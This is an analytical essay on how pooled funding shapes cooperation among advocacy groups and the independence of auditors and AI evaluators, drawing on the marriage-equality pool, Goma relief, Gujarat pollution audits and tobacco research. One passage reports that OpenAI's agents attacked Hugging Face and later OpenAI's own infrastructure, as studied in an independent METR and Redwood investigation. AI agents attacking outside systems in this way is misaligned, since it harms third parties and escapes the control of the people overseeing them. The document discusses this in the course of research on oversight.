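Advocacy groups that want the same law may still compete for the grants that pay their staff. A shared funder can give them a reason to cooperate or leave them competing for grant renewals. Nearly all the evidence comes from American rights campaigns and foreign aid, and most of it consists of histories and interviews.

### Why allies compete and when they join forces

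The sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald compared a social movement to an industry in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). Organisations with the same broad aim are like firms that sell similar products, and the people who give them money and time are like customers. An organisation has to survive to serve its cause, so it also looks after its income. McCarthy and Zald predicted that new groups in a crowded movement would choose narrower aims or tactics to set themselves apart. In *Social Movement Industries* (1980), they added that groups with similar aims would compete more directly when money became scarce.

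Groups compete for members because most volunteers have few free evenings. They also compete for credit, since donors like to fund groups that win. If a dozen groups work on a bill that passes, the one donors credit for its passage will find it easiest to fund its next campaign.

Similar groups also depend on the same donors, who can easily replace one group with another. How hard the groups compete therefore depends a good deal on how secure their income is.

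In a coalition, organisations work together toward a shared aim but keep their separate identities. Suzanne Staggenborg's *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986) found that American abortion-rights groups joined forces when they faced an unusual threat or opportunity that none could handle alone. When the urgency passed, ideological disputes and the needs of each organisation divided them. A coalition also needs staff and money, which its members may want for themselves. Having its own funding reduces this strain, and a shared pool could provide it. But donors may prefer coalitions that already work well, so the survival of a well-funded coalition doesn't prove that money held it together.

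*Social Movement Coalitions* (2017), a review of later research by Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos, lists five things that help coalitions form: personal ties between groups, organisational structures that suit joint work, shared beliefs or identity, the political environment, and resources. A funder directly controls only the resources. It can build personal ties by bringing its recipients together, but it has much less power over what they believe and almost none over the threats they face.

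### How a marriage pool got its recipients to agree

The Civil Marriage Collaborative, an American funding pool for same-sex marriage campaigns, is the clearest case of funders drawing advocacy groups together. Soskis (2018), in *Philanthropy’s Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, reviewed its history for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that is one of the largest funders of AI safety.

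The foundations that created the pool in March 2004 included Gill, Haas, Open Society, Bohnett, Ford and Atlantic Philanthropies. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors counts 11 contributors at the start and 14 later, most of which already had relationships with one another. The Proteus Fund, a non-profit, housed the pool. In the pool's first year, it made 19 grants to 17 organisations in ten states, totalling $935,000, an average of just under $50,000 per grant.

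The pool distributed about $20 million over its lifetime, which fits the roughly $2 million a year given in Candid's *Funding the Marriage Equality Movement*. Its contributors put $153 million into the cause altogether, so the pool handled only about an eighth of their money. As in Humanity AI, they controlled the rest themselves. Some contributors also made short commitments. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* records a $100,000 payment for 12 months in 2010.

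In November 2004, voters in 11 states approved bans on same-sex marriage, with an average of 70% in favour. Some leading gay rights organisations wanted to retreat from the issue. Early the next year, the Gill Foundation and the Haas, Jr. Fund invited 26 leaders to agree on a strategy, according to the consultancy Bridgespan. According to a magazine profile quoted by Soskis, Tim Gill, the software entrepreneur behind the Gill Foundation, could tell the big organisations to get along, though not what to do. His representative shut the conference room doors and said that nobody would leave without a plan.

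They did leave, but a working group of their staff had a plan ready by June, drafted mainly by Matt Coles of the American Civil Liberties Union. It divided the 50 states by how much each could realistically achieve. Ten would get same-sex marriage, ten would get civil unions, and ten would get a weaker form of legal recognition. In the other 20, the aim was to move public opinion and build local groups. The movement would take the issue to Congress or the federal courts only after enough states had changed their laws. Every major gay rights group signed on.

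A plan like this makes allies less likely to interfere with one another's work. A group in a cautious state knows that slow work on public opinion counts as a contribution, and one in a promising state knows that others won't start a national lawsuit that could undo its progress. The groups still compete for money but no longer have to compete over strategy in every application.

After losing votes on same-sex marriage in California in 2008 and Maine in 2009, the contributors halved the number of states they funded. Together with Freedom to Marry, the main national campaign group, they also required state groups to submit a public education plan and polls showing enough support. This favoured groups in states that were already close to winning. In 2012, Maryland fell short of Freedom to Marry's conditions, so the Human Rights Campaign paid for the work there instead. Maryland voted for same-sex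 marriage, which shows that having more than one possible funder helped even among allies who shared a plan.

Freedom to Marry also coordinated a research group in which several organisations shared findings on how to persuade voters and tried not to duplicate work. It analysed more than 85 sets of polling data from earlier campaigns. The group found that talking about love and commitment persuaded more people than talking about legal rights. Such a finding is close to a public good within the movement because every state campaign can use it.

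New York's legislature rejected a marriage bill in 2009. Two years later, Freedom to Marry and its partners pushed local and national groups to sign an agreement to coordinate through one new organisation. That campaign had to raise more than $1.8 million, and the bill passed in June 2011. The pool had earlier given nearly $1.3 million to one of the groups. But a new governor who made the bill a priority had also taken office, so the agreement doesn't fully explain why the bill passed.

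### How much of the unity came from the pool

Soskis found little indication that the groups would have united behind the same formal plan without pressure from the foundations. He thinks they might have come together eventually, but later and more loosely, with more room to back out. That seems a fair judgement of the money's effect, though Staggenborg's work suggests another explanation. The groups had just suffered 11 defeats in one night, the kind of threat that brings allies together without a funder. Many of them had already started to coordinate in the 1990s, after a Hawaii court ruled against the state's ban on same-sex marriage.

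Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Some say activists pushed for the joint plan to attract more money, while others say the Gill Foundation initiated it. Freedom to Marry's history says its founder and a board member arranged the creation of the pool itself. These disagreements may be honest differences of memory, but they also show how hard it is to learn what a pool achieved from people whose reputations depend on the answer.

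It is even harder to show that the pool changed votes. The strongest evidence comes from Maine, where the pool spent $1.6 million. An evaluation that the pool commissioned found that support for same-sex marriage there rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011, before any ballot campaign had begun, and stayed at about that level until the state voted yes in 2012. But support was also rising nationally, and a national tracking poll first found a majority in favour in August 2010, before the new messages had spread widely. Without a similar state that got no money, nobody can say how many of Maine's six points came from the public education campaign.

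The pool also didn't unite everyone. In May 2009, a political consultant named Chad Griffin announced a federal lawsuit against California's ban, the kind of lawsuit the joint plan had been designed to prevent. That same day, nine gay rights groups published a letter opposing such lawsuits. When Griffin asked for money at an event for Gill's network of donors, Gill denounced the idea as naive. Griffin then raised $3 million to $5 million from wealthy people in Hollywood.

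Once Griffin had filed the suit, the other groups began to help him, because they couldn't stop it but might influence it. The Bohnett Foundation, a contributor to the pool, even became the largest funder of Griffin's organisation. In 2013, the Supreme Court let a ruling against California's ban stand, and same-sex couples there could marry again.

If the pool had controlled all the money for the cause, Griffin might never have gone to court. The lawsuit succeeded, which shows that a movement can lose a winning strategy if a single funder decides which strategies get money. The lawsuit's critics may still have been right to worry, since a Supreme Court defeat in 1986 had set the movement back for years.

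### Competition for short contracts in Goma

In *The NGO Scramble*, Cooley and Ron (2002) studied how funding affects relations between international aid organisations. Their clearest example is Goma, in what was then Zaire, where hundreds of thousands of Rwandans took refuge in 1994. More than 200 relief organisations went there over the next two years, and many worked on contracts from the UN refugee agency. The agency resembled a shared funding pool in that it gets most of its money from governments and awarded it in Goma through competitive tenders.

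In war relief, contracts usually lasted three to six months. An organisation had to hire people, rent offices and lease equipment before it could start, and it could recover those costs only by winning more contracts. One relief group, which Cooley and Ron call Refugee Help because it requested anonymity, covered 13% of its headquarters' costs with money from Goma at the height of the crisis. Its managers recalled that head office constantly asked about contracts.

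Armed men who had taken part in the Rwandan genocide were living in the camps, where they sold some of the aid and recruited fighters. Many of Refugee Help's staff saw the problem, but the organisation never held an internal conference on it or wrote a position paper. It could have asked other groups to join it in halting food deliveries until someone removed the fighters. But if the others kept working, Refugee Help would lose its contracts and the deliveries would go on. During one security crisis, another relief group signalled that it would take over at once if Refugee Help paused even briefly. The Belgian branch of Médecins Sans Frontières protested only after deciding to stop bidding for contracts in Goma.

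Cooley and Ron found that in Kyrgyzstan, contractors for three separate funders each drafted their own pension reform. A member of one project admitted that pooling resources would have been better than having each team spend six months gathering data. A common funder could have prevented this duplication, but in Goma many groups shared a funder and still feared losing their contracts. Reducing the number of funders is therefore not enough if recipients still have to compete for their funding again every few months.

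Such rivalry can also have causes other than contracts. In wartime Bosnia, the Red Cross, UN troops and European monitors all wanted to show that they were protecting prisoners of war, though nobody was paying the troops or monitors specifically for prison visits. Prison commanders preferred inspections by the troops or monitors, which were quicker and less thorough, and sometimes turned the Red Cross away by claiming that one of the other two had already visited.

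The main objection to this argument is that Cooley and Ron didn't study a similar crisis in which relief groups had long contracts, so the silence in Goma may have had other causes. Refugee Help was keeping thousands of people alive and might have stayed for that reason alone. Its officials also mentioned the frantic pace of work and their fear that the fighters would turn on them. Cooley and Ron acknowledge that three cases can't settle the matter.

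Burger and Owens (2011), in *Receive Grants or Perish?*, followed a large sample of Ugandan non-profits from 2002 to 2008. Access to grants seemed to be the main factor in which ones survived, as Cooley and Ron would expect. But funders appeared to award grants out of habit, and more effective groups were no more likely to get them. If so, groups that already have grants may be safer than the staff in Goma felt, and new groups may have little chance however good they are.

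Cooley and Ron recommend longer contracts and unrestricted funding for reputable groups, so that a group can admit a project is failing without risking its own survival. They also recommend that groups have other sources of income. Catholic Relief Services, for example, has turned down government contracts it considered misguided, often because it could draw on money from Catholic dioceses. The European AI & Society Fund's unrestricted grants and two-year renewals are closer to this advice than the contracts in Goma were. But the Ugandan evidence suggests that long grants to familiar groups leave less for newcomers.

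The two cases also differ in how easily the funder could replace a recipient. In Goma, one relief group could take over another's food deliveries within days. A campaign group from Oregon couldn't have taken over from the one in Maine, which had local volunteers and knew the state's politicians. National AI policy groups probably fall in between. Several can draft a bill or brief a senator, but each has its own contacts and its own standing with one party or the other.

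### When money changes what groups work on

Groups that depend on a funder may also change their aims. Cooley and Ron report that after the war in Bosnia, local organisations that had been helping victims with psychological trauma turned to reconstruction because donors' priorities had changed. Not every group complies so readily. *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors* (2020) describes varied reactions among Lebanese organisations whose donors changed direction, although it also describes such organisations as caught in a dependency trap.

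In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis argues that money from the Garland Fund drew the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) towards fighting segregation in education, the work that eventually led the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools in 1954. Charles Garland created the fund, formally the American Fund for Public Service, in 1922 with most of an inheritance of about $1 million. At the time, the NAACP was best known for its campaign against lynching and mob violence. Francis calls the fund's influence "movement capture", a process in which funders use a vulnerable organisation's need for money to change its agenda.

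The main objection is that the NAACP may have wanted to change course anyway. James Weldon Johnson, who led the organisation in the 1920s, sat on the Garland Fund's board, so the NAACP could also have influenced the fund. John Fabian Witt debated the point with Francis in *Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?* (2021) and attributed more of the decision to the NAACP's leaders. The Depression also shrank the fund, which paid out only a fraction of the $100,000 it had approved for the legal campaign, so it is less likely that the money alone kept the NAACP on its new course. And since Garland was the only major donor, the case is better evidence about dependence on one funder than about pools with many contributors.

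In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation grants across the black civil rights movement from the 1950s to 1980. They found that foundations mostly reacted to protest rather than starting it. The money went largely to moderate groups and to organisations run by professional staff. They argued that this patronage steered the movement towards lawsuits and lobbying and away from mass protest. But Congress had passed the main civil rights laws by 1965, and enforcing them took lawyers, so foundations may have been paying for work that the movement would have turned to next anyway.

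Herbert Haines found in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) that moderate civil rights groups received more money from outside the movement as radical groups became more active between 1957 and 1970. He called this a positive radical flank effect. Donors alarmed by the radicals apparently decided to support moderates they could work with.

However, riots broke out in many American cities in the same years, and public concern about civil rights was growing anyway. With only 14 years of data, it is hard to tell whether donors were responding to radical organisations, the riots or this growing concern. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg avoided this problem with online experiments in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). People who read about a movement with a faction that used radical tactics became more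 supportive of its moderate faction. The experiments measured attitudes, though, and people are much readier to express sympathy than to donate.

If Haines is right, a funder that gets all its recipients to adopt the same moderate position may reduce the total money available to them. Radical and moderate groups could then also be helping each other even while they argue in public, so open disagreement wouldn't prove that they are harming each other.

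### AI groups that want a halt and AI groups that want rules

AI advocacy groups disagree about their basic aim more than the marriage campaigners did after 2005. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international halt to developing the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised a 2023 letter that asked labs to pause for six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

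Other groups want development to continue under stricter rules. Encode, founded by young activists, and Americans for Responsible Innovation both press for such laws. Groups such as the AI Now Institute focus more on workers' rights, surveillance and the power of large companies, and some would object to being called part of the same movement as PauseAI.

These groups also draw on somewhat different donors. Coefficient Giving, which funds research and policy work, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn is another long-standing donor. The Future of Life Institute makes its own grants, funded largely by a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The foundations behind Humanity AI mostly support the groups that work on rights, labour and democracy. A group that loses one of these donors can't always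 turn to another, because the donors, like the groups, disagree about what the problem is.

Some of these groups have still worked together. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. More than 100 organisations signed a letter against the provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. This cooperation fits Staggenborg's finding that a threat brings allies together, and there is no public evidence that a common funder arranged it. Encode and two other advocacy groups also sponsored the advanced AI transparency law that California passed later that year.

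### Rival political funds

The largest known sums in AI advocacy have gone into American elections. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes three political funds in October, shortly before the congressional elections.

| Fund | Donors named | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna: $25 million. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with their firm: $50 million | Opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" |
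| Public First Action | Anthropic: at least $40 million | Opposes a federal law that would override state AI rules |
| Guardrails Alliance | None | Formed to counter Leading the Future |

Leading the Future was spending millions of dollars to influence at least 48 races. Reuters lists donations to it totaling $75 million, nearly twice the minimum given for Anthropic. The Brockmans reportedly backed out of a pledge to give the fund another $25 million. The fund says it wants a "responsible national regulatory AI framework", and an affiliated non-profit has run advertisements supporting one national standard in place of separate state rules. Anthropic's chief executive has called overriding the states' rules "too blunt".

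OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave their own money, not the company's. Its staff are also divided. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, and to groups that backed him. Bores supported the right of states to pass AI safety laws, and Brockman did not want him to win. At Anthropic, employees and executives supported the same side with their donations.

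People at the top of OpenAI and Anthropic financed opposite sides of a political fight despite contributing to the same two research pools. They might have fought harder without the pools, but nothing in the record suggests that the pools reduced the conflict.

Leading the Future is a pool in the loose sense, since it combines money from several donors and spends it under one plan. It unites people who agree so that they can defeat their opponents. A hypothetical election shows why this differs from a pool that includes all sides of an argument. Two camps each have four donors, and each donor would gain $40 million if its side won. As in the contest model, a camp's chance of winning is its share of total spending. A donor deciding alone how much to spend counts only its own $40 million, while donors who agree on a joint budget count the $160 million their whole camp would gain.

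| Who agrees on a joint budget | Camp A spends | Camp B spends | Camp A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither camp | $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Camp A only | $25.6 million | $6.4 million | 80% |
| Both camps | $40 million | $40 million | 50% |

Camp A gains by pooling first, and camp B then has to pool too to catch up. Once both have pooled, each has the same chance of winning as at the start but has spent four times as much. The contest costs more because pooling solves the free-rider problem among the donors within each camp.

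Real elections are more complicated. Some campaign spending informs voters, donors have limited money, and pooling may make the debate fairer by helping a camp that was previously too poor to be heard. But the marriage campaign shows signs of the same escalation. In the 2008 vote on California's same-sex marriage ban, supporters of the ban raised more than $39 million. Its opponents fell behind early, made a desperate appeal for donations and raised more than $44 million, but still lost. In AI politics, Guardrails Alliance was formed in response to Leading the Future.

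The Civil Marriage Collaborative's money therefore helped its recipients cooperate and also strengthened them against churches and conservative groups that were raising money of their own. In AI advocacy, a fund that ends quarrels among allies may likewise start a fundraising race with their opponents, so any assessment of whether a pool promotes cooperation should consider both camps.

### What is documented about rivalry between AI advocacy groups

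The electoral contest between the funds is well documented, because American law requires many political donations to be public. The groups' statements also make clear that some want to halt AI development and others want to regulate it. Much less is known about how groups broadly on the same side affect one another. No published study appears to have measured whether AI advocacy groups draw grants, staff or press attention away from each other, or whether groups with a common funder cooperate more than others.

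Francis's account of the NAACP might suggest that a group paid by a foundation that favours regulation would hesitate to call for a halt. Haines's work might suggest that PauseAI's protests make moderate groups look more reasonable and help them raise money. Both ideas are plausible, but they are conjecture when applied to AI. PauseAI's founders also chose their aim before they had any major funder, so a group's position may determine which donors it attracts, rather than donors determining its position.

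Grant records could help distinguish these explanations. It would be evidence of steering if recipients changed their public demands soon after their foundation changed its priorities, while similar groups with other funders did not. To test the effect of a pool, researchers could record how often its recipients sign joint letters or sponsor bills together before and after their first grant, and compare them with applicants that were narrowly rejected. Outsiders don't have the list of rejected applicants, but the four pools described earlier could supply it.

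## Whether researchers and auditors paid from a pool stay independent

When a lab chooses and pays the group that tests its models, the group has a reason to go easy on it. A harsh report can delay a product, and the lab can hire someone else next time. If labs keep rehiring the testers who cause them the least trouble, other testers notice and start to compete on leniency as well as on price and skill, even if nobody takes a bribe.

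A shared pool can pay a tester regardless of what it finds, but this protects the tester's independence only if the contributors can't choose the tester, decide what it examines or block its next contract.

### What an honest report costs the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator works for four labs, makes a profit of $300,000 a year from each, and finds a serious fault in one lab's model. If that lab hires its own evaluators, reporting the fault might cut the evaluator's chance of another contract from 90% to 30%. Reporting it would then cost the evaluator an average of $180,000, which is 60% of $300,000.

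Now suppose the four labs pay into a pool, and a committee of their representatives decides each year whether to renew the evaluator's $1.2 million of work for all four. The lab with the faulty model is only one of the four represented on the committee, so an honest report might cut the chance of renewal by just 15 percentage points. But if the committee didn't renew, the evaluator would lose its whole income instead of a quarter of it.

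| Who decides on the next contract | Income at risk | Fall in the chance of renewal | Average loss from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab whose model has the fault | $300,000 | 60 points | $180,000 |
| A committee of the four labs | $1.2 million | 15 points | $180,000 |
| An outside body that assigns work at random | None | None | Nothing |

In this example, the labs' committee makes retaliation less likely but more damaging, so the evaluator is no freer than before.

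Checking an evaluator's work can make hiding a fault more expensive than reporting it. If someone repeats a fifth of the tests, and an evaluator caught hiding a fault loses the whole $1.2 million, hiding a fault costs $240,000 on average. Reporting it costs $180,000, so a severe penalty could keep an evaluator honest even when the lab hires it.

Neither safeguard helps if contributors choose the question. A lab could pay for an honest test of whether its model helps people write computer viruses, but never for a test of whether the model evades its own controls. The published result would be accurate and reassuring, but the public would learn nothing about the second danger.

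### How auditors in Gujarat became more honest

The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, a court there began requiring highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and the regulator could take away the licence of a firm that filed false reports.

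Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit at the time, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need such an audit and randomly placed about half under new rules for two years. A lottery chose each plant's auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a fifth of the readings unannounced, usually within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned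 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good.

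| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

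About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator usually ordered closure or cut off the electricity only when a plant polluted far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest auditor. Similarly, a pool that produces honest evaluations of AI may not change what labs do unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer acts on those evaluations.

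### Why the pool may not deserve the credit

The Gujarat experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. Random assignment, the flat fee from the pool and the re-checks were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would work alone. If a pool had paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win clients. Without re-checks, auditors might have accepted the higher pay and still not taken the readings.

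The bonus for accuracy began a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. When it started, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such jump at the other plants. But the researchers did not randomly choose who got the bonus, so something else might have changed at the same time.

The plants also did not pay into the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a pool that the assessed companies pay into, as labs do with the AI Safety Fund.

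The regulator changed its system because of the trial. In 2015, it issued new guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it also adopted predetermined fees. Duflo and colleagues estimate the trial's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors after a few years.

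Copying this system for AI would be difficult. Competent auditors who measure the same wastewater should get similar readings, but honest evaluators may disagree about a model because they asked it different questions, so a re-check would have to distinguish dishonesty from a reasonable difference in method. AI evaluators may also need weeks to learn how a lab's systems work, while a new auditor can sample wastewater on the first day. When auditors need time to learn a company's systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them to the same company for more than a year.

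### Two research bodies that industries helped to fund

Researchers paid from a pool can avoid questions that might upset its funders, as well as soften their answers. Two American bodies, both funded by companies whose sales the research could hurt, show how much a pool's rules matter.

In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and car and truck makers founded the Health Effects Institute to study the harm from air pollution. The government and the manufacturers each pay roughly half of its core budget. An independent board runs the institute, and a committee of outside scientists chooses the studies. When a study ends, another committee that had no part in choosing or supervising it reviews the results and publishes its comments with them. The institute publishes unwelcome findings too and takes no position on policy.

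A dispute in the late 1990s tested these rules. Two large studies had found that people died earlier in American cities with more fine-particle pollution, and the government was using the studies to justify stricter limits. Industry groups wanted the underlying data, but the researchers had promised to keep the participants' records confidential. The institute chose an outside team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski and arranged for it to see the records. In 2000, the team largely confirmed the original findings.

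In 2002, researchers on another of the institute's studies found that a software setting had inflated their estimate of how many deaths followed short-term rises in pollution. The institute published new estimates, which were lower by up to half. The correction weakened evidence that the government had used, whereas Krewski's result had been unwelcome to the manufacturers.

Cigarette makers set up a joint research body in 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. They announced it in newspaper advertisements that promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A board of respected scientists awarded its grants, and it spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades.

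Much of this money went to basic research on the biology of cancer and other diseases, which did not address whether cigarettes caused them. From the 1960s, the companies' lawyers also chose "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board. Lisa Bero and colleagues studied leaked company documents and found that the lawyers favoured work that could help the industry in court and in politics (*Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program*, 1995). In 2006, an American judge ruled that the companies had committed fraud for decades, partly through the council.

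The scientists may have been honest. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed researchers with grants from the council for *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991). Most who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The companies could pay such people to study something else while telling the public that the science was unsettled.

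| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Government and manufacturers, about half each | Tobacco industry |
| Who chose the research | Outside scientists | A scientific board for ordinary grants, lawyers for special projects |
| Who judged finished studies | A separate committee of scientists | No equivalent separate committee |
| Role in public debate | Publishes results for both sides, takes no policy position | Helped the companies cast doubt on the harm from smoking |

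The council also had a board of good scientists, so such a board was not enough to keep research independent. Unlike the council's contributors, the institute's couldn't bypass the scientists or decide which results to use. They also wanted different answers, so each could expect the other to object if the research began to favour one side. This may have protected the institute as much as its written rules did, but two cases are too few to tell whether the rules or the opposing interests mattered more.

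The Alignment Project has a similar mix of public and company money, and government staff run it. The AI Safety Fund lost some of its protection from the labs' influence when their own association took over running it from the Meridian Institute. The foundations that help finance the fund might object to biased research, but the announcements don't show whether they can overrule the labs. Either pool could easily improve by having a separate committee publish its judgement of each finished study, including those that found nothing.

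### Who pays AI evaluators

Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing the labs' money. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, gets almost all its funding from donations. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. It also receives money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, and through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR doesn't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading labs.

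Labs give METR free use of their models, and METR needs their permission to study unreleased ones. METR has disclosed that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR also shares an office building with some lab employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the labs.

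In the summer of 2026, METR investigated a lab that it depended on for access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood had worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's introduction to the report says that METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy.

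OpenAI could still remove text before publication. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes the removal. The investigation focused on one week in July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI had investigated the affair and planned to prevent another. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

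METR removed one reason to be lenient by refusing payment, but OpenAI still controlled the building and the data, and more money wouldn't have changed that.

Labs also control how much time evaluators get. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

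Labs have begun to offer some evaluators much closer access. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. But Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to other companies, and publishing a damaging report may make those products harder to sell.

That arrangement seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations. The letter, which has more than 100 signatories, states that a lab should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it. Payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator should have full control over what it writes. The lab may ask for time to remove sensitive information, but should otherwise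 let the evaluator publish its findings and evidence.

Labs could still pay evaluators under the letter's recommendations, but the funding arrangements should let an evaluator be confident of keeping its income after an unflattering report. A flat fee can't provide that confidence if the lab may hire someone else next year. A pool could, provided the lab has no say in whether the evaluator's funding is renewed. The letter also recommends that each lab give access to several evaluation organisations and allow them to explain publicly where they disagree. This would work roughly like Gujarat's re-checks.

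The White House accord, in which six companies volunteered to bring in external auditors, is much vaguer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could therefore hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

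### A clearinghouse that would assign the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the system closest to Gujarat's. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse, and labs that chose to join would pay it a fee. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, use the fees to support them and assign one to each audit. Labs would therefore pay for audits without choosing the auditors. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly, which it would not do under the labs' planned Standards Authority.

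The clearinghouse's weak point is that membership would be voluntary, so a lab with something to hide could stay out and one that disliked its assigned auditor could leave. Even in Gujarat, where audits were mandatory and plants could be closed for not complying, about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit report in each of the two years. Some may have believed that the requirement didn't apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. Labs would be more likely to stay if governments bought models only from members or insurers charged members less.

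The clearinghouse would also need enough auditors to assign. NPR quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes outside verification, as saying that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Perhaps only two or three could run a given biological test, and a lottery between two groups offers little protection if both have worked closely with the lab. The federation therefore wants part of the fees to help new auditors start up. The clearinghouse could also face political pressure, and the federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

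Fathom prefers a market, which it describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set safety standards and license competing organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would volunteer for the checks to gain public trust and more legal certainty. Competition could make the checks better and cheaper, but Gujarat's auditors also had licences and competed for business, and the result was cheap, inaccurate reports. If companies may choose their own verifier, the government would need to re-check some of the verifiers' work and revoke licences when it finds false reports.

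Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve a range of test methods. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund's original management by the Meridian Institute as a precedent. But Meridian closed and the labs' association took over, which shows that a fund can lose its independence when its administrator closes. A pool's founding agreement could prevent this by naming a successor that the contributors don't control.

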